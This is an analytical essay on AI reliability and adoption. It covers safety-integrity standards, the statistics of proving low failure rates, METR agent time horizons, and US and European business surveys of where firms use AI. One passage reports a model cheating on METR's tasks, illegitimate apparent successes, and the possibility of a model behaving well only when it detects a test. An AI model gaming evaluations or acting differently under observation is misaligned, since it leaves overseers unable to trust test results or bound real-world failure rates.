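ISO 26262, the standard for cars, grades a malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in situations where it would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Sudden loss of steering at motorway speed gets the top grade, ASIL D, because it could kill people, cars spend much of their time at such speeds, and few drivers could recover. If at least nine drivers in ten could recover, the grade would drop to C. So a mistake that someone can catch in time gets a looser limit, as it would in the break-even formulas.

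*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the aviation limit among the models for its tests of AI agents. Regulators based that limit on accident records, which showed that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. For new designs, they therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to one failure per billion hours.

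Web companies set their limits differently. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an error budget, which is the share of requests that a service is allowed to get wrong. A team can keep releasing new features until the budget runs out, and then it stops and works on reliability. In the book's example, raising a service with $1 million in revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% availability would be worth $900, so a team would do it only if it cost less.

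The hourly limits for plants and cars cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software instead fails whenever it meets a situation that its programmers got wrong, so the standards mostly require stricter development methods at higher grades, not proof of a failure rate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, tells developers to assume that the software will fail and to grade it by the harm that could follow. Nothing like the hourly limits applies to a chatbot that a doctor consults or a risk score that a judge reads, though both can do serious harm.

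### Why testing cannot show the strictest limits

Developers do not write out the rules that a neural network follows, so reviewers can learn less about how it will behave from examining the developers' methods than they could with ordinary software. The case for its safety therefore has to rest more on testing.

If a system fails at a rate p per trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

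p ≈ 3/n

This is why the hospital needed about 3,000 doses without an error to show an error rate below one in 1,000. A test rig can put a shutdown valve through 3,000 demands in a few weeks. Showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software can make the earlier hours irrelevant.

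Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that testing whether a system meets a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission would take more than a century, even with 10,000 copies running at once. They also rejected two popular shortcuts. Models that extrapolate from the faults developers have already fixed would need about as much test time. Running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote helps only if the programs rarely fail together, and measuring how rarely they do takes just as long.

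Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking instead how much confidence a record without failures justifies. If an observer starts with no particular beliefs about a system and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. The observer could conclude from this record that the system will run for a million hours only if they already believed something close to that.

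Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years at 25 miles an hour around the clock. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and reported crashes are much more common than deaths, the outcome people most want to avoid, so they take less driving to measure. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate with 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Driverless fleets have since begun to build up this kind of record.

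Even if two AI systems fail equally rarely, the one whose failures kill will therefore wait far longer for approval.

### What else can count as evidence

No manufacturer has ever tested an airliner's software for three billion hours, so regulators certify airliners based on the developers' methods, analysis of the design and experience with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence matters, but doubt that anyone can show it is strong enough to support a figure of one in a billion.

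Prior evidence shortens the test only if it rules out systems that are slightly too dangerous. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system is practically faultless, and think that otherwise it fails once per million hours. After three million hours without a failure, their doubt falls from 10% to about half a percent, with a thousandth of the testing that the 3/n rule requires. But suppose the alternative is one failure per 100 million hours, which is still ten times too many for an airliner. Then the same three million hours without a failure only reduce their doubt to 9.7%.

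Redundancy could also reduce how reliable each system needs to be. Two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on one in a million if their failures are independent, but on one in 20,000 if a twentieth of each system's failures coincide with the other's. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having 27 programmers write the same program separately and running each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar data may well share weaknesses too.

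Simulation can speed up testing by skipping the uneventful parts. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive dangerously around a driverless one at critical moments. This revealed crashes 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. At the upper end, 8.8 billion miles shrink to 88,000. The estimate depends on how accurate the simulation is, and more simulated miles will not reveal a hazard that nobody modelled.

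Monitoring reduces the harm if a system turns out to be unreliable, though it doesn't make proving reliability any faster. A company can put a few units into service, watch them closely and add more as the record grows. If one fails, the company can stop the others before they repeat the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of staged expansion in safety-critical work. It requires someone to accept that the first users bear an unmeasured risk.

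### Standards written for AI

Standards bodies have only recently begun to say how AI fits into this system. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in January 2024. Technical reports give advice but set no requirements, and the two bodies have been developing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed this one. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the training data, design and monitoring of AI in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO uses when an industry wants guidance before a full standard is ready.

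The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It concentrates on systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of July 2024 recommends starting with applications where a failure would do less harm and learning from them before moving to riskier ones. It also separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because a system that continues to learn could soon differ from the one that was certified. A joint American and European industry group has been drafting a common development process for both regulators to accept.

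Under these documents, developers are expected to argue, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable, but none of the documents sets a general failure rate for neural networks to meet. The aviation programmes support fairly directly the claim that AI is used first where errors are most tolerable, since aviation regulators plan to admit it in that order.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Designers can often use AI in a dangerous process without proving that the AI is safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can affect safety only indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on safety. In the pressure vessel, a neural network might adjust the heating to save fuel while a simple pressure switch shuts off the heat in an emergency.

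An indirect effect can still be large. The shutdown in the earlier example failed on one demand in 2,000. When the pressure climbed too high once every five years, that meant one burst in 10,000 years. If the neural network's mistakes push the pressure too high five times a year, there will be one burst in 400 years, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. Because the plant now needs the shutdown more than once a year, engineers also have to assess it against the hourly limits.

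A second design lets the AI control the process directly but uses a simpler program to enforce safety limits. Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers work out the range of conditions from which a simple, well-tested controller can still bring the system back to safety. The complex controller runs the system while conditions stay well within that range. A monitor checks the speed, pressure or position many times a second and switches to the simple controller if the system approaches the edge of the range.

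Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) worked out how reliable engineers can claim such a pair to be. A short program may be simple enough for mathematicians to prove correct, so engineers can estimate how likely it is to contain any fault at all. If the complex controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and engineers put the chance that the simple one has a fault at 1%, the chance that the pair fails on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Engineers can multiply the two figures without assuming that the programs fail independently, so they can establish this limit without running 300,000 tests on the pair.

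The method works only if simple instruments can measure the danger and the system has a safe state to fall back on. A hospital can fit a drug pump with a maximum dose that no software can override. The cap will stop a tenfold overdose, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug or a dose that is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. A driverless car can brake for an obstacle that its neural network missed if a radar that doesn't depend on the network detects it. For a legal opinion or a diagnosis, no simple program can tell a dangerous answer from a good one. AI may therefore run unattended in physical machinery earlier than in paperwork whose errors do less harm, which the simple form of the adoption claim would not predict.

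A human reviewer is a weak substitute for an independent safety system. Engineers who add up the protections around a chemical process commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, which is at the edge of SIL 1. The functions with the strictest limits are therefore ones that machines already perform. An AI system that replaced such a machine would be compared with a very low incumbent error rate and would save little in wages, so both terms in the break-even formula would make it harder to justify.

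### What current systems achieve

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run each agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate on a task from how long it took the experts. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

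Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Across six recent models, the 50% horizon was roughly four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. At the 80% horizon, an agent still fails 20% of the time, which is twice the rate that the loosest safety integrity level allows.

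These figures are rough, and the best models already exceed them. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter, though their doubling rate changed by less than 10%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities METR tests were also getting harder to measure.

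METR currently estimates that horizons double about every 129 days. If that trend and the fitted curve both held, agents' failure rate on three-hour tasks would fall from 20% in April 2026 to 1% after about two years, and to one in a million after about eight. Applications that can tolerate only one failure in a million would then adopt AI nearly six years later than those that can tolerate 1%, even if regulation and inertia caused no delay.

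Neither assumption is safe at such low failure rates. METR expects the trend to look similar at higher reliability, but it publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, where a single broken task could distort the result. Extending the curve gives the early Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Because success depends so little on length in that range, a small change in the assumed curve would shift the 99% horizon a lot. At 99.9999%, the curve gives a horizon of about two thousandths of a second, which is too short to correspond to any real task.

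Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

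The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark horizons are partly projected from other test scores, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The in-house figures are probably the better guide for a buyer deciding whether to remove a reviewer.

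### Getting the same answer twice

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. METR found that on tasks near its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company can learn not to give an agent tasks it always fails, but inconsistent failures are much harder to plan around because the agent may fail a task it has previously done correctly.

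Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running 15 models five times on each task, at the settings that should make their behaviour most repeatable. One set of tasks involved web research and handling files, and the other simulated airline customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds about half the time scores close to zero.

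All the models had low consistency, including those released in mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers how well agents handle disruptions and estimate their chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and almost not at all in web research. Agents handled technical faults such as failed connections well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded a request.

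Some results were more encouraging. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, which helps a reviewer decide what to check. In web research, however, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. But after removing faulty tasks, the researchers had only 26 customer-service tasks, or 130 runs per model. By the 3/n rule, a model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in every 43 runs.

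Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents need to be more reliable when they act alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They say coding assistants are widely used despite not being very reliable because people review their work. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, have long argued that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical work, but the raw results on consistency do not depend on that view.

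Records of ordinary use also show success falling as tasks get harder. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models succeeded in 67% of sampled conversations on its chatbot site. The rate was 78% for everyday personal tasks, which would have taken a person 1.8 hours on average, and 61% for software development, which would have taken 3.3 hours. When businesses connected their own software to the model, the rate was only 49%, although about three quarters of this use was automated. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded. Each business record was a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so the 49% may understate how often the whole job succeeded. The data come from November 2025, and current models are much stronger.

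On factual questions, a model that declines to answer does less harm than one that guesses, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. One answers 60% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the others, so it is wrong 18% of the time. The other answers only 5% of the remaining questions wrongly, so it is wrong 1.5% of the time. Models with the same share of correct answers can therefore need very different amounts of checking.

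### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate per hour

At a conference in October 2026, Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said industrial customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while leading models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans*). Taken literally, these figures mean that models fail 150,000 times as often as customers would accept. Venkatarayalu expected operators to stay involved and trust to build gradually, much as the adoption claim would predict for buildings and factories.

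Neither figure, as quoted, has a unit, and their meaning depends on it. If a controller makes one decision a second with 99.9999% accuracy, it makes an error about once every 12 days. If every error were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be 360 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. If the controller made one decision a day, the same accuracy would mean one error in about 2,700 years, which is within SIL 3.

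Safety standards also count only dangerous failures, whereas a benchmark counts an untidy report and a deleted database as one failure each. Suppose an agent handles ten tasks an hour and fails at 20% of them. If one failure in 1,000 is dangerous and goes uncaught, dangerous failures occur once every 500 hours, a rate far above any SIL limit. If only one in a million is dangerous and goes uncaught, they occur once every 500,000 hours, which would meet SIL 1. The agent's benchmark score is 80% in both cases. OpenAI's 46% is an even poorer guide to dangerous failures, because the other 54% may include tasks on which a person stepped in before harm occurred.

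A test score predicts reliability in real use only if the test resembles that use. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, but an AI system in a factory or hospital has to handle whatever cases arise. The share of difficult cases may be quite different from the benchmark's, and it can change when a supplier alters a form or a new drug comes onto the market.

Cost can also keep an accurate system out of use. At the same conference, Ecolab, which manages water and hygiene for businesses, said that running the best model on high-volume work was sometimes more expensive than employing people. The company later cut those costs by 70% to 80%. Before the cut, there would have been little reason to use the model for some jobs, even if its errors did no harm.

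The 3/n rule is also valid only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on its tasks. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In an earlier METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of apparent successes were illegitimate. Reviewers can correct for the cheating they recognise, but if a model behaved well only when it detected a test, passing any number of trials would not put an upper bound on its failure rate in use.

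## Business surveys: which sectors and functions use AI

The main official record of where US businesses use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming, divides them into six groups and sends its questions to one group every two weeks, so each firm receives them every 12 weeks. The survey drew about 20,000 replies per round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

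The Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.8% in late 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), to 10% in September 2025. The first round with the new wording found 17.3%, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. A shop that used a chatbot only for its emails could have answered no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI, so a chart that joins the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

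The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new name would confuse anyone, but so far it seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied, a consultancy that tracks the survey in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, reports that 24.6% of firms used AI in the last round before the change, 24.2% in the first round after it and 25.0% in the next, which the Bureau collected in the first half of November.

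### Sectors with costly errors are not at the bottom

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives rates for several sectors in the round that ended on 3 May 2026. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports later rates, apparently from July, and Kent Applied gives health care rates up to November. The manufacturing rate below comes from the jump Allen measured when the survey wording changed.

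| Sector | May 2026 | Latest rate | All firms at the time of the latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 43.7% (July) | 21.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | – | 37.6% (July) | 21.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 36.0% (July) | 21.7% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | 25.3% (November) | 25.0% |
| Retail trade | about 14% | about 14% (May) | 19.8% |
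| Manufacturing | – | about 12% (December 2025) | about 18% |

Goldschlag puts the standard errors for single sectors at 1 to 3 percentage points, so the November gap between health care and all firms could be sampling error. But health care has been above the national rate in all 26 rounds since November 2025, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking of other sectors has been fairly stable. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which includes national results from the winter of 2025–26, lists education among the sectors that use AI most, and agriculture, transport and construction among those that use it least. For early 2026, Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption Shows Early Negative Correlation With Job Growth* adds the management of companies to the top group and accommodation and food services to the bottom. The order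 was much the same in 2023–24, when the Bureau was still asking about the production of goods and services, according to a poster on the National Academies website that ranks all the sectors. Agriculture had the lowest use, followed by construction, transport, accommodation and food, mining, and wholesale trade. Health care was in the middle, and finance, management, real estate, education, professional services and information were at the top.

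In 2023, only 1.2% of accommodation and food businesses used AI in what they produced, and the sector was still among the lowest more than two years later. If the harm that errors can do decided which sectors used AI first, food service would be near the top of this list, since a clumsy menu description does a café almost no harm, and finance and health care would be near the bottom. The adoption claim therefore fails as a forecast about whole sectors when any use of AI counts.

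The order looks much more like a ranking of how much of each sector's work is done at a desk. Allen similarly takes the high rates in finance and professional services as a sign that firms use AI most for cognitive and analytical work. Construction is a poor test because its mistakes can kill people and most of its work is physical, so it would be late to adopt AI under either explanation.

Firm size only partly explains the differences between sectors. Willison found that, on average over six survey rounds to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four. Most shops are small, but retail's rate of 14% in May was below even the rate for the smallest firms in the whole economy, which was just under 20%. Size does not account for finance's lead either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*,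 a 2026 Census working paper, found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance over the winter, when the rate for all firms with at least 250 employees was around 30%.

Sectors are also a crude way to compare the harm that errors do. The health care and social assistance sector includes child care but excludes drug companies, which count as manufacturers, and life-science laboratories, which count as professional services. Within health care and social assistance, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Doctors have at least as much to lose from a mistake as care homes do, but they have far more paperwork. The sector's average matters less than what doctors use AI for and the order in which they adopted those uses.

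### Main work and office work

Defenders of the adoption claim could reply that banks and clinics use AI only where mistakes are harmless. The change in the Census question makes growth harder to measure, but it allows a rough test of this reply. The old question counted firms that used AI to make what they sell. The new one also counts firms that use it only for marketing, accounts and other support work. The old rate divided by the new one is therefore roughly the share of AI-using firms that used it in their main work.

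| | Old question, autumn 2025 | New question, late 2025 | Old as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 68% |
| All firms | 10% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Finance and insurance | 16.6% | 30% | 55% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 39% |

The sector rates are calculated from the growth and jumps that Allen reports. If fear of errors kept AI out of the main work of finance, its rate of AI use would be far below average, but it is close to average. Finance also had the steadiest growth of Allen's five industries under the old, stricter question, rising 127% in the year to September 2025. So even with the reply, the claim doesn't hold for finance unless people were reviewing most of that use, which neither question measures.

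Manufacturers fit the reply better. Only about two in five of those that used AI used it to make goods, where a mistake can ruin a batch or injure someone. But exposure predicts the same result, because a language model can write a brochure but can't operate a lathe. The shares are approximate. All four are a little too low because AI use grew in the weeks between the two questions, and some firms may have ignored the detailed wording of the old question.

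### Functions fit the forecast better

In the winter of 2025–26 the Bureau added questions about 15 business functions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 replies. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology (IT). The fewest used it in distribution, production and sourcing. Of the firms using AI, 57% reported using it in three functions or fewer.

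The ranking of functions, with marketing at the top and production at the bottom, matches the adoption claim. A forecast based on error tolerance is more likely to work for functions than for sectors, because the harm an error can do varies more between the functions of one firm than between the averages of two sectors. In a hospital, for example, an error in a drug dose can do far more harm than an error in a fundraising letter.

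Strategy is harder to reconcile with the claim. A bad decision about which market to enter can ruin a company, and the owners may not find out for years, so strategy should rank near the bottom if the claim is right. Most firms probably use AI there to gather background or draft a plan that managers then debate, so several people can catch a mistake before it does damage. That would fit Brooks's version of the claim, in which a person in the loop is enough. It would also mean that a function's name is a poor guide to how much harm AI's errors do in it.

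IT is also ambiguous. Its errors range from trivial ones in help-desk replies to more serious ones in firewall changes, but technicians can often test a change and reverse it.

The ranking also depends on which firms use AI. Law firms and software companies adopt it most, and they need to attract clients but have no factories and little warehousing. Production and distribution would therefore rank low among AI users even if every manufacturer with AI used it on the factory floor. A fair comparison would cover only firms that have both of the functions being compared and similar use for AI in each.

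Bonney and colleagues also reported how workers used generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Among firms whose workers used such tools, 85% used them for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Writing is both low-risk and quick to check, so its popularity does not help us choose between theories of adoption. Document analysis is more informative because checking it properly is slow. If slow checking were enough to rule out a use, few firms would use AI to analyse documents. Either the saving is large enough to justify careful checking, or people do not check carefully.

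### The reasons firms give

Most firms that avoid AI say they have no use for it. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use it in the next six months, about 63% told the Census Bureau that it was not applicable to them, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge, and the same share cited privacy or security. About 7% cited cost and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. Firms could choose several answers. The department found that the state's results were close to the national ones on every measure of use it compared.

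In the state, 56% of firms had no plans to use AI. This group included the firms that thought AI was irrelevant to them, which made up over a third of all the state's businesses. That would explain the low rates in food service and construction even if errors played no part. Concern about errors could still play a part, because a café owner who expects a chatbot to muddle the orders might also tick "not applicable".

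European firms give different answers, mainly because Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, puts its question only to firms that have considered AI. According to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), 70% of these firms in 2025 cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection and privacy. Only 18% said AI would not be useful.

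These figures suggest that many firms never consider AI because they see no use for it, and that skills and legal risk, including who is liable for mistakes, become important concerns for those that do. Error tolerance may therefore have more effect on whether a firm adopts a particular use than on how many firms use AI at all.

The UK government asked about accuracy more directly in its *AI Adoption Research*, a survey that predates the current generation of models. Some businesses worried about data security and the accuracy of AI outputs, but most of those with concerns said these neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. A firm could truthfully say this after limiting AI to work where errors hardly mattered, so the finding shows that worries about errors rarely stop adoption, but not how much they influence where firms use AI.

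The reasons firms give for using AI deserve some suspicion. TechInformed describes a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms told the Census Bureau with what happened later. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries, although firms' forecasts of their own AI use had become accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

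### Obstacles across European industries

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether adoption is in fact lower where more firms report obstacles. They used Eurostat's surveys for 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025. Each observation is one industry in one country in one year, such as a country's hotels in 2023, and the outcome is the share of those firms that use AI. They also ran the analysis for "extensive" adoption, meaning at least three types of AI. In outline, their regression is:

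share using AI = obstacles + capabilities + incentives + workforce age + other controls + country effect + industry effect + year effect

The method gives each of the first five groups of factors the weights that best fit the data. Obstacles are the shares of firms that report each kind of difficulty. Capabilities include staff training, computing specialists and well-organised management, and incentives include regulation and support for research. The last three terms absorb fixed differences. For example, the industry effect accounts for hotels using little AI everywhere, and the country effect accounts for a country being ahead in every industry. The remaining question is whether a country's hotels, when unusually many of them report a given obstacle, use less AI than one would expect of hotels and of that country.

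Low adoption was most strongly associated with an obstacle Cette and colleagues call mismatch, which combines a lack of suitable data, a lack of expertise, incompatibility with existing systems, and doubt that AI would be useful. This association grew over the period. Cost and legal, ethical and privacy concerns had weaker associations with low adoption, which shrank over the period. Capabilities and a workforce mostly aged 25 to 49 were associated with higher adoption. Rigid hiring and firing rules were associated with lower adoption in industries with high staff turnover.

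Legal uncertainty is the obstacle most closely related to error tolerance, because it includes liability for harm an AI system causes. More than half of the firms that had considered AI still cited it in 2025, but it predicted which industries adopted AI less well than before. Firms may have stopped letting legal doubts hold them back, or they may have found uses, such as drafting, to which the doubts did not apply. In the second case, fear of harmful errors would still influence what firms used AI for, even as it lost influence over whether they used AI at all.

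The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the obstacle results. They measured obstacles in the same year as adoption, so each could have affected the other. Later adoption could not have changed capabilities, incentives or workforce age, which they measured before the period began. An industry that takes up AI quickly may run short of specialists and discover that its data are disorganized. Adoption would then raise complaints about mismatch, making the obstacles look less harmful than they are. The results could also overstate the harm. Eurostat asks why a firm does *not* use AI, so a firm that adopts it no longer has a reason to report an obstacle. Complaints would then fall as adoption rose, even if the obstacles had never stopped any firm from using AI.

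The regression can show that a lack of data matters more than it used to, but not how much later AI reaches an industry because errors there are costly. Mistakes in banking cost more than mistakes in retail in every country and every year, and the industry effect absorbs this along with every other constant difference between the two industries.

### One answer for very different technologies

A firm that says it uses AI may mean a camera that rejects faulty bottles or a chatbot that answers a manager's questions. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these uses with surveys of Danish private firms that have at least five employees. It links 2,326 replies from 2023 and 1,907 from 2024 to government records of each firm's finances and staff in 2022. Denmark is useful to study because it has the highest AI adoption in the EU, at 42% of firms in 2025 compared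 with 20% across the EU.

Pulito and colleagues distinguished generative AI from what they call core AI, which comprises machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. About half of the firms were using generative AI by 2024. Larger and more digitised firms were more likely to use both kinds. Firms using core AI tended to have more employees with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while those using generative AI tended to have more graduates in other subjects. The researchers attribute part of the difference to cost, since anyone can open a chatbot, while a machine-vision system requires data, specialists and some changes to how work is organised.

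The two kinds of AI also tend to differ in whether a person checks each output. People usually read what a chatbot writes, if only because they asked for it. A camera on a bottling line inspects thousands of items an hour, and nobody reviews each decision. If surveys report one figure for both kinds, it can rise because more firms use reviewed chatbots, even when the use of unattended systems is flat, or the reverse. The Danish study also doesn't record whether people review outputs, but it shows that different firms adopt the two kinds, so a sector's total is a poor guide to which kind its firms use.

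Exposure is the main alternative to error tolerance as an explanation of where AI is used first. Pulito and colleagues also compared several published indices of exposure with firms' actual adoption. Indices based on how well AI performs at various abilities predicted adoption better than those based on patents or on the tasks that language models could speed up. A researcher who controlled for exposure with a poor index would leave some of its effect in the data, and could easily mistake that effect for caution about errors.

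### Any use and unattended use

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely, even for the same months. Allen compared three surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms had used AI, about 41% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of workers were employed by firms that used AI. Most of the gap comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce, and large firms use AI most. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but its data come from the payments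 company Ramp, whose customers are not a random sample.

The leading sectors are the same in the worker survey as in the Census one, with 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services using generative AI. So the finding that serious errors do not keep AI out of a sector holds under both ways of counting. However, all of these counts include even very light use. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

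The Census Bureau's question about whether AI has taken over tasks from employees comes closest to measuring unattended use. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 10.1% of AI-using firms nationally said that it had, while 16.1% had used AI to replace other software or equipment. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms where AI had taken over tasks had handed over only a small number. That leaves about 3% of AI-using firms, or one in 200 of all firms, that had handed more than a few tasks to AI by early 2026.

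Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of users relied on AI solely to assist with tasks that employees still do. That figure seems to leave out the 51.5% of AI-using firms that told the Bureau AI had not assisted, replaced or created any tasks. Including them would lower the share to about a third. Either way, AI rarely replaced tasks even when it was already common in marketing, finance and medicine, which fits the idea that people start using AI before they let it make decisions.

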